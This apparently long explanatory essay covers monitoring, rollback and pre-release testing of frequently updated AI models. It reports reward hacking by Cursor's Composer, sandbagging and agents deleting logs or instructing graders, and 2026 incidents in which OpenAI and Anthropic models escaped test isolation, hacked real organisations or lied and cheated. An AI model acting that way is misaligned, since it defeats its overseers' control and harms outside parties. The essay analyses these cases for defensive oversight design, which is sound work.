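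Graders count only harms on a predefined list. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to look for other harms without having staff read private chats. A model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any group whose summary still reveals private information. Analysts then browse the remaining groups on a map or in a hierarchy of topics.

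In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In real use, it exposed a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, a pattern not visible in any single conversation. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, so a daily run on 50,000 would cost roughly $9,000 a year at the same rate.

The minimum group size protects privacy but can hide rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. If a harm occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, a sample needs about 500,000 conversations to contain 50 cases, and the system would still have to group them all together.

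Fixed test prompts remove the variation in what users ask. The company sends the same prompts to its live servers every hour or every day, by the same route as users' requests, and compares the replies with earlier ones. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) measures the distance between the current distribution of replies and that of either the previous period or the original baseline. As with the regression gate, only the comparison with the baseline catches slow drift.

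Software that looks for such drift needs testing too. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), one method raised an alarm on all 90 streams of data that had not drifted. Another raised an alarm on only 14 and caught all 100 of the changes it was tested on. A company can estimate its monitor's false-alarm rate by running it on recorded data from a period with no known faults.

User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, but the people who send them are not a random sample. One participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Someone the model has flattered or misled may see nothing to complain about. Reports are therefore more useful for discovering a problem than for estimating how common it is.

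The company also needs a log of every change to the model, prompts, tools and servers. Each entry should record when the change went live and what share of traffic it reached, so that staff who receive an alarm can immediately list the possible causes. This is difficult when teams and data centers keep separate logs, a problem that workshop participants also raised.

### A worked example of detection delay

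Suppose a company grades 50,000 conversations a day, and a certain harm occurs in 10 of every 100,000, or 5 a day on average. The count varies by chance, so the company raises an alarm only when it finds 12 or more cases in a day. If the rate hasn't changed, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives a 0.55% chance of reaching 12 on any one day, or a false alarm about every 183 days. If an update doubles the rate, the average count rises to 10 and the daily chance of an alarm to 30%, so the company catches the change after 3.3 days on average.

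The delay exceeds nine days in about one case in 25, so staff looking for a cause should check at least nine days of changes. With 40 such categories, a false alarm occurs about every five days because each category adds another chance of one. Regression gates with many metrics often block harmless updates for the same reason.

The table shows how the delay depends on the grader and the sample size. Its figures are illustrative, and I set each alarm limit to keep false alarms rare.

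| Conversations graded per day | Grader | Flags per day, before and after a doubling | Alarm limit | Days between false alarms | Average days to catch the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | No errors | 5 and 10 | 12 | 183 | 3.3 |
| 50,000 | Misses 20% of real cases | 4 and 8 | 10 | 123 | 3.5 |
| 50,000 | Wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations | 55 and 60 | 75 | 168 | 29 |
| 500,000 | No errors | 50 and 100 | 70 | 231 | 1 |

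False flags are a much bigger problem than missed cases here. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations adds 50 false cases a day to the 5 real ones, so a doubling of the real rate raises the total by only 9%. As in a canary release, the solution is to check every flag a second time. A person could read 55 flagged conversations a day, but 40 categories would produce 2,200, so the company would probably need a slower, more careful grader to check most of them.

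A running total makes better use of the same counts. Each day, software adds that day's number of cases minus 7 to the total, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and raises an alarm if it reaches 7. With an error-free grader and 50,000 conversations a day, this gives a false alarm only about every 350 days and catches a doubling of the harm rate after 3.0 days. The running total helps more with smaller changes, catching a 50% rise after about 9 days, compared with 13 for the daily limit of 12.

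After an alarm, the harm from a faulty update continues until staff confirm the fault and restore the earlier version. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, and an update doubles the rate of harmful ones from 10 to 20 per 100,000, or 20,000 a day. If the alarm takes 3.3 days, confirmation takes one day and rollback takes another, the exposure (the number of harmful conversations before the company reverses the update) is about 106,000. Half of those would have occurred with the old version.

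Automatic monitoring of a single agent can be much faster. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI incident report in which the company's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. Authority to stop the run immediately could have saved hours, far more than a faster monitor would have.

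### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August and September 2025, Anthropic took up to a month to find and fix three faults in the systems that serve Claude. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

| Fault | Live in 2025 | Models affected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | From August 5, with a fix on September 4 | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations |
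| Misconfigured servers | August 25 to September 2 | Sonnet 4, and Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and errors in code |
| Compiler bug | From August 25, with rollbacks on September 4 and 12 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable next word sometimes disappeared from the choices |

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Routing was "sticky", so a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%, so customers' experience of the same model differed greatly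 by platform.

The compiler bug was the hardest to reproduce. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could give different answers for which word was most probable. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden a deeper error in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. Engineers removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the cause. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

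Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting. One reason, according to the postmortem, is that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). A test that grades only the final answer would miss an error the model makes and then corrects, but a user watching it work would notice.

The routing error was probably harder to find because correctly routed requests diluted its effect on the overall pass rate. Suppose a request sent to the wrong server fails 20 percentage points more often than usual (an illustrative figure). If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.16 points. Detecting that fall would take about a million replies from before the fault and another million from after it, using the regression gate's formula for separate samples and assuming a 70% pass rate.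 If 16% are misrouted, about 2,500 replies from each period would be enough. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would take only about 70 replies from each. Monitoring results should therefore record which server, platform and software version produced each reply.

Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that nobody has submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the faulty replies. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to recent changes, and staff did not immediately suspect that day's traffic change.

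Users' detailed reports helped Anthropic isolate the faults, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The log also shows that the diagnosis remained uncertain. On September 9, Anthropic announced that it had resolved two separate issues, but three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably, and by running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A test on a separate copy of the model cannot find a fault in the software that directs users to servers. The company also promised tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes software engineer Mike Hearn, who objected that Anthropic seemed to lack unit tests, which check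 one piece of code at a time, and was relying on more evaluations instead. His objection applies to the bug that produced stray characters, for which Anthropic added a test to its deployment process. It applies less well to the compiler bug, because that bug appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated conditions.

The new measures did not prevent the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. Anthropic again credited users, who had sent specific examples through the program's feedback command. The faults did not affect Anthropic's API, so test prompts sent directly to the model would not have revealed them. A company that sells a complete product should therefore run some of its fixed prompts through that product.

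### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Monitoring is harder still when a company replaces the model faster than it can detect a fault. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train its programming model, Composer, on the responses of real users. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current checkpoint and converts their responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs automatic tests for major regressions, and deploys the new checkpoint if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

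Cursor trains on real use because simulating the person who directs the model is hard, while simulating a computer is fairly easy. It also keeps the cycle short so that the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behavior. Training on an older version's behavior would make the model more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures. The figures also do not measure harms that leave users satisfied, such as a security flaw in code that appears to work.

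At this pace, the 3.3-day delay in the worked example would span about 16 checkpoints, and staff checking nine days of changes would have to review 43 checkpoints. The company could still restore an older checkpoint quickly. But if the fault came from the reward, further training would probably reproduce it, so engineers would also have to correct the reward.

Composer learned to exploit the reward in at least two ways. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model called a tool with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. The second behavior was harder to recognize. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and code it did not write could not lower its score, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting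 risky edits. Asking is often appropriate, but nothing in the reward limited it, and the rate of editing began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

### When the monitoring signal is also the reward

Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. Complaints are a useful monitoring signal because they usually rise when replies get worse. If a company trains the model to reduce complaints, the model can do so by giving better replies or by making bad ones harder to notice. Suppose users complain about 10% of 1,000 bad replies, producing 100 complaints. Training could halve that number by cutting the bad replies to 500, or by leaving all 1,000 in place and making users half as likely to notice each one. The company would see 50 complaints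 either way and could not tell from the count which had happened. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a similar weakness, because OpenAI used ratings both to train the model and to judge it.

Cursor replies that real users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work will object. Each attempt to exploit the reward then serves as a bug report, and if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

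Cursor's own examples only partly support this. Users may well have disliked the broken commands, but Cursor was discarding those cases, so their dislike never affected training. In the second example, the problem showed up in a separate measurement, the rate of editing, and staff then had to work out that the model was avoiding risk. People will object to a fault they can see within the hour or so that Cursor usually spends collecting feedback, but they are much less likely to object to one that appears months later or harms somebody else.

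The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a programming assistant that uses continual learning, meaning that its weights change as it serves people. When it refuses a request, some users push back, perhaps by explaining that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it gradually learns to give in. Its earlier safety evaluation then no longer describes how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it and few users complain.

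Cursor keeps each checkpoint fixed while testing it and while people use it, so its process is not fully continual. But the same pressure can build up over many checkpoints if the tests between them do not measure refusals. Evaluating a continually learning model more often also makes the evaluations part of what it learns from, so it may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer.

The Oxford initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its evaluated state and logging what the model learns. It also proposes checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals still exist, though the tools for this are not yet mature. A simpler step a company can take now is to keep the grader's labels and all traffic from test prompts out of training and hide them from the training team, as it does with part of the regression gate. These measurements still lose some value if engineers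 keep adjusting the reward until the hidden scores improve.

### How outsiders detect unannounced changes

Customers and researchers cannot see a provider's change log, but they can test whether a model has changed. Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token it could write. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to detect changes with the one-letter prompt "x" and a one-token reply.

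Log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because other users' requests and differences in hardware affect the calculation. The researchers therefore send the prompt several times in each of two periods and average the log probability of each token. Their test statistic is

*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *m* is the number of different tokens returned, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two periods. To find out whether *S* is larger than chance would explain, they shuffle the results between the two periods many times and recalculate it.

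The researchers tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, or the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. It had more trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller adjustments to a model. Using the method to check one model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that compare written answers. An earlier project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day cost $5 a day and closed after 40 days.

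Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints (particular models at particular providers) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. All but three involved models with public weights, which users might have expected to stay the same. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. As a result, the researchers could not check most of their findings against an independent record.

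The main limit on monitoring with log probabilities is access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without them, using prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. Even with the randomness setting at its minimum, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model's weights usually breaks the tie, so the same token then appears every time.

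The method uses five such prompts and asks for three replies to each. If the ties are exact, an unchanged model gives the same token in all three replies to any one prompt a quarter of the time, but does so on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

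These tests can show that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. New hardware can trigger them as easily as new weights, so their best use is to prompt a fuller evaluation. They can also miss faults that affect few requests. While Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of traffic, an hourly test would have encountered it about once every five days. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model.

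Companies can run the same tests on their own models to catch changes they never approved. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### What monitoring misses

Monitoring cannot measure conversations that a company does not keep or is not allowed to analyze. The Clio study, for example, excluded business accounts, API customers and customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data. The measured rate of harm may therefore differ from the true rate, as with replayed conversations. The company can run fixed prompts on the servers these customers use and ask the customers to report incidents. It can do neither for people who download a model's weights and run it themselves.

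Monitoring can also miss unexpected kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model trained for long tasks. Limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access while it developed new evaluations. Clio-style summaries can help find unknown problems, but people have to recognise that an unfamiliar group of conversations is harmful.

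Some harm happens outside the conversation. A person may follow bad medical advice and never return to the chatbot, or an attacker may exploit a flaw in generated code months later. Tamkin and colleagues also caution that Clio cannot determine with certainty what users intend. A small harm spread across thousands of people may not be noticeable in any one case. To find these harms, a company would need follow-up surveys, field studies or reports from hospitals and security teams, all of which take much longer than 3.3 days.

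A model may also conceal what it is doing. Rein thinks current AI systems are still fairly bad at this, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. But *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports a number of new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. Rein recommends treating the software that records and displays an agent's actions as critical to security, and everything the agent writes as untrusted. An agent could delete evidence if it can edit its own log, or write instructions telling a grader to label its transcript harmless.

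## Harms that must be tested for before release

Monitoring finds a fault only after the fault has affected someone. In the worked example of detection delay, the alarm goes off when graders find 12 cases in a day, so at least 12 harmful conversations have taken place before staff hear of the problem. A company may accept that price for invented facts or excessive flattery, but not for an epidemic. Checks during or after release can therefore replace earlier tests only if the harm is:

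- frequent enough to appear in the company's sample within days
- visible in the data the company collects
- reversible, or minor enough that the company can accept the cases that occur before a rollback

The sycophantic GPT-4o update roughly met these conditions. The flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, a grader told to look for it could have found it, and OpenAI restored the old version within days. But the rollback could not undo decisions people had made on the model's advice.

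### Harms that fail the conditions

| Harm | Frequent enough to count? | Visible to the company? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | No, very few people try | Partly, since questions can resemble ordinary research | No |
| Serious cyberattack | Attempts may be, major successes are not | Partly, since much of the attack happens elsewhere | Only in part |
| Theft or publication of weights | No, once is enough | Publication is, theft may not be | No |
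| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Unknown | Poorly, if the model hides it | Depends on what the model changed |

Biological weapons are the clearest example of a harm that a company can't count on detecting after release. Someone planning an attack can spread innocent-looking questions across several accounts and do the rest of the work in a laboratory the company never sees.

Cyberattacks are a mixed case. A company can count and block many crude attempts, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rates Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Withdrawing such a model stops new attacks but doesn't recover stolen data.

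A company can't withdraw weights once it publishes them, so it has to finish every test first. Somatirtha, in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*, reported that OpenAI had twice delayed an open-weight model, the second time for further safety tests. Stolen weights can't be withdrawn either, and the company doesn't choose when they are stolen. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that evaluators can claim to have found what attackers would find only if they have better access to the model than attackers do. A thief with the weights has as much access as the evaluators, so they can't make that claim about theft.

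Sabotage is the hardest harm to test for, before or after release. A misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Evaluators can give it chances to misbehave when it seems to be unobserved, but as Barnett and Thiergart note, such tests can reveal misalignment but can't show that a model is aligned. When a company can't rely on monitoring to catch a harm, its pre-release tests for that harm may also be weak, in which case it has to limit what the model can access.

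### Carrying an earlier result forward

A company that updates its model weekly cannot repeat slow tests for these harms each time, so it needs an argument that the last result still holds. This argument is easiest to make when the last test found a dangerous ability, because the company can assume that later versions have it too and keep the same safeguards. The company can conclude much less when a model fails to show the ability. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, tools or training might have produced a success.

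Companies usually justify applying a reassuring result to later versions by pointing to a safety margin. Suppose a company treats a 50% score on a set of hacking tasks as dangerous, the last fully evaluated version scored 20%, and no weekly update has added more than 2 points. At that rate, the score would take at least 15 updates to reach 50%. A cautious company might repeat the full evaluation after seven.

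New software around a model can use up a safety margin at once. In a 2024 case that Barnett and Thiergart cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. More reasoning time can have a similar effect, since agents perform better when testers allow them more computing power. A company can guard against this by testing with the longest reasoning time and the strongest tools that any user can get. The result then stays valid if the company raises a default setting within that range, but not if it adds a new tool or raises the maximum.

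Short proxy tests can check whether a model is getting closer to a dangerous capability. The company tests every update on a few related tasks, such as the separate steps of a cyberattack, and runs the full evaluation if the score jumps. This works only if the related skills improve before the dangerous one does. Barnett and Thiergart write that the gap between them may be so small that a model crosses it before the next test, or that both may appear together. A model that narrowly fails every step might also learn the missing parts from material in its prompt. Proxy tests also cannot show a jump once models have nearly perfect scores. Cisco's chief AI scientist told Axios in July that there was "a crisis in benchmarking", and that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test.

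Test results for a safeguard can sometimes remain useful after a model is updated. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes model-level protections, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, from system-level ones. A classifier that reads only the text of requests and replies does not change when the model's weights do, so earlier attempts to get past it remain informative. Refusals learned in training and classifiers that read the model's internal activations need new tests after every change to the weights. Even the text classifier needs retesting if the new version can write in a form that is new to the classifier, such as a code, or act through a new tool. If somebody steals the weights, the text classifier's test results no longer matter, because the thief can run the model without it.

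Anthropic's joint system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example of reusing test results. The two share weights, so one test of the underlying model covers both, and Anthropic needs separate evidence only for the safeguards.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September 2026, shows that models with similar names can behave differently when their weights differ. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had come out earlier the same month. If the company had relied on the alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, it would have approved a worse-behaved model about a month later. A margin below a capability threshold does not show whether a model will use the abilities it already has.

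### Whether public release is the right checkpoint

In July 2026 Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argued that public release was the wrong moment to focus on. Axios quoted his post on X: "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already." Some evaluators therefore want outside tests during training.

Barnett and Thiergart made a similar argument in 2024. The public can misuse a model only if it has access, so a company can test a finished model and decide not to release it. But a misaligned model can cause harm with only the access its developers give it while they train and use it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework partly reflects this, since it requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

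The argument is strongest for agents that can run code and reach a network. Release still matters, because even a model that would never act against its developers can help a criminal, who usually gets access at release. Companies therefore need a safety check each time they connect a model to more systems or let more people use it.

### The incidents of July 2026

Hobbhahn's remark followed a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models were running with reduced safeguards so testers could see their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

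The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds details from OpenAI's later report. Agents that should have been isolated from each other used a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet. The service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so no release review would have covered it.

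OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models, unlike OpenAI's, did not technically escape.

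The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that these were not controlled comparisons, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

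The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so detection took about three months. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic had mostly checked samples of evaluation transcripts after the fact, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

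Both companies then changed how they test. Anthropic paused cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and added a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to:

- keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins
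- check that the task is solvable, because agents look for other routes when it isn't
- write limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model exceeds its limits

OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

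These incidents complicate any rule that requires more testing before release. Testers have to remove a model's safeguards to learn what it can do, and a capable model is most dangerous without them. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. A dangerous-capability test now needs its own secure environment, and preparing one adds time to an evaluation that was already too slow for weekly updates.

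### OpenAI's pause and its new reviews

OpenAI's first slowdown, announced in August, included two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI paused again after an incident on September 20, when an agent in training found a gap in the network controls and questioned an outside chatbot. The run continued for hours after the monitor's alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown had failed, so someone had to stop the run by hand.

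The incident also exposed a fault in OpenAI's safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured arguments about risk, based on evidence. Aviation and nuclear power use them, and OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had assumed in its existing case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. Because the assumptions were written down, OpenAI could see which part of its argument had failed.

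OpenAI's November 18 account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The wider halt may have begun later. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to pause within hours of disclosures made on Friday, September 25. If so, some other training continued for about five days after the incident. OpenAI abandoned the affected model's run and planned to start a new one.

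According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now says that a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring of all activity |
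| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Alignment training, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Many more users, tasks and outside systems | Alignment training, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

Before OpenAI lets its staff use a model, a step it considers a major change in risk, it tests the model's alignment and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, partly by replaying employees' recorded programming tasks. Before release, it also examines the alerts from staff use and has outsiders test its most capable models. During research, a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, compared with two and a half hours on September 20. OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach, and it keeps having teams of its own models try to break out of them.

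The reviews put checks where Hobbhahn wanted them, but OpenAI still judges its own evidence. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal advisory group may examine the decision at each stage, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI also admitted outside assessors in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They are only a partial check because their access is limited.

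### What earlier checkpoints do to update speed

OpenAI says that its stronger evidence requirements slow releases. Monitoring also takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. If a company's total computing power is fixed, this much monitoring leaves it able to run about 17% less training and testing, since 1/1.2 is about 0.83.

In April 2026, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It flagged over 10% of the tasks for faults, including some that rewarded cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

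How much the new reviews slow ordinary updates depends on which updates need them. If every update had to go through both reviews and the period of staff use, and each took a week, every fix would reach the public three weeks late. OpenAI's September document calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A company on Cursor's five-hour cycle could not write a new safety argument for each checkpoint.

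A developer could write one safety case for a whole class of training runs with fixed data sources, tools and network access. The case would apply to each checkpoint as long as automatic checks confirmed its assumptions, and would be suspended if a run gained a new tool or an open connection. The developer would then repeat the slow work when the training setup changed rather than at each release, but would still need to test each checkpoint's behavior.

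A fixed delay would work poorly with this arrangement. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports former OpenAI board member Helen Toner's view that slowing down should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard. Under that rule, an update with good evidence that it meets the standard could be released within days, while another might wait months. OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

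### The case against waiting

Pre-release tests have a poor record of predicting how agents fail. OpenAI released a model trained for long tasks for limited use by its staff before anyone had seen the model's new kinds of failure. More weeks of the old tests would probably have revealed little, because those tests did not resemble the work. OpenAI found that models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this one to retain them. It also replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored access.

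OpenAI's account is good evidence for limited, monitored use, but it does not support skipping tests for irreversible harms. OpenAI could pause access because only a small number of employees had it, and it could contain the failures it described. It published the account on July 20, one day before it disclosed the breach at Hugging Face.

Delay can also leave people with a worse version. Suppose the live model produces 20,000 harmful conversations a day and an update would halve that. A four-week evaluation would then allow 280,000 harmful conversations that the update would have prevented (illustrative figures). Waiting is worthwhile if

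*p* × *c* × *L* > *b* × *t*

where *p* is the chance that the update introduces a severe harm, *c* is the chance that the evaluation would catch it, *L* is the loss if nobody does, *b* is the harm the fix prevents each day and *t* is the evaluation's length in days. Here *b* × *t* is 280,000 conversations. If *p* × *c* is one in 1,000, waiting pays only if the severe harm is as bad as 280 million of these conversations. If it is one in a million, the figure rises to 280 billion.

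The type of change is a rough guide to *p*, which nobody can measure precisely. Tightening a filter or restoring an evaluated version adds no new ability, so the company can usually release the change once it passes the regression gate. Retraining the model to fix the same fault may change it in other ways. A poor evaluation lowers *c* and weakens the case for waiting for its results, which is a reason to improve slow tests before making them longer.

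Security tools raise a similar conflict. OpenAI argues that advanced AI can give defenders an advantage for a brief period, so withholding a model also withholds help with finding and repairing flaws. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells such models, but the partners with early access to Mythos Preview did find thousands of serious flaws. Giving vetted defenders access first reduces the harm from delaying release without giving every attacker the same tool.

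When an update combines an urgent fix with new abilities, the company should separate them if possible. It can release a filter or prompt change the same day to reduce the harm, and keep the retrained model in testing until the evidence of its safety is ready.

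## A working schedule for weekly updates

The example in this section is an invented chatbot service with 10 million conversations a day and one update a week. All its figures are illustrative. Its developers finish each update on a Wednesday. Unless someone stops the update, it reaches all users 12 days later, on a Monday.

| Day | Step | What stops the update | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
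| Wednesday (day 1) | Freeze and classify the update | A change that triggers a full evaluation | Safety lead |
| Wednesday night and Thursday (1–2) | Regression gate | A metric that fails twice, or any failure on an item no version should fail | Software |
| Thursday night and Friday (2–3) | Replay of recorded conversations, automated audit, expert use | A predicted harm rate above its limit, a new misbehavior, or a tester's specific concern | Any reviewer or tester |
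| Monday to Wednesday (6–8) | Canary release to 1% of users | A harm rate above the control's by the preset amount, or a serious user report | Software or the engineer on call |
| Thursday to Sunday (9–12) | 10% of users | The same, with enough data to detect smaller differences | Software or the engineer on call |
| Monday (13) onward | All users, with production monitoring | A monitoring alarm or a serious user report | The engineer on call, at any hour |

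### From the freeze to full release

On Wednesday, the developers freeze everything that affects the model's replies. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines a system's configuration as its code, data, data-processing rules, model, prompt and running environment, and says all of them must be recorded to reproduce past behavior. The safety lead, who does not report to the product team, then checks the list of changes against the triggers. An update that loosens a filter or adds a powerful tool leaves the weekly schedule and waits for a full evaluation.

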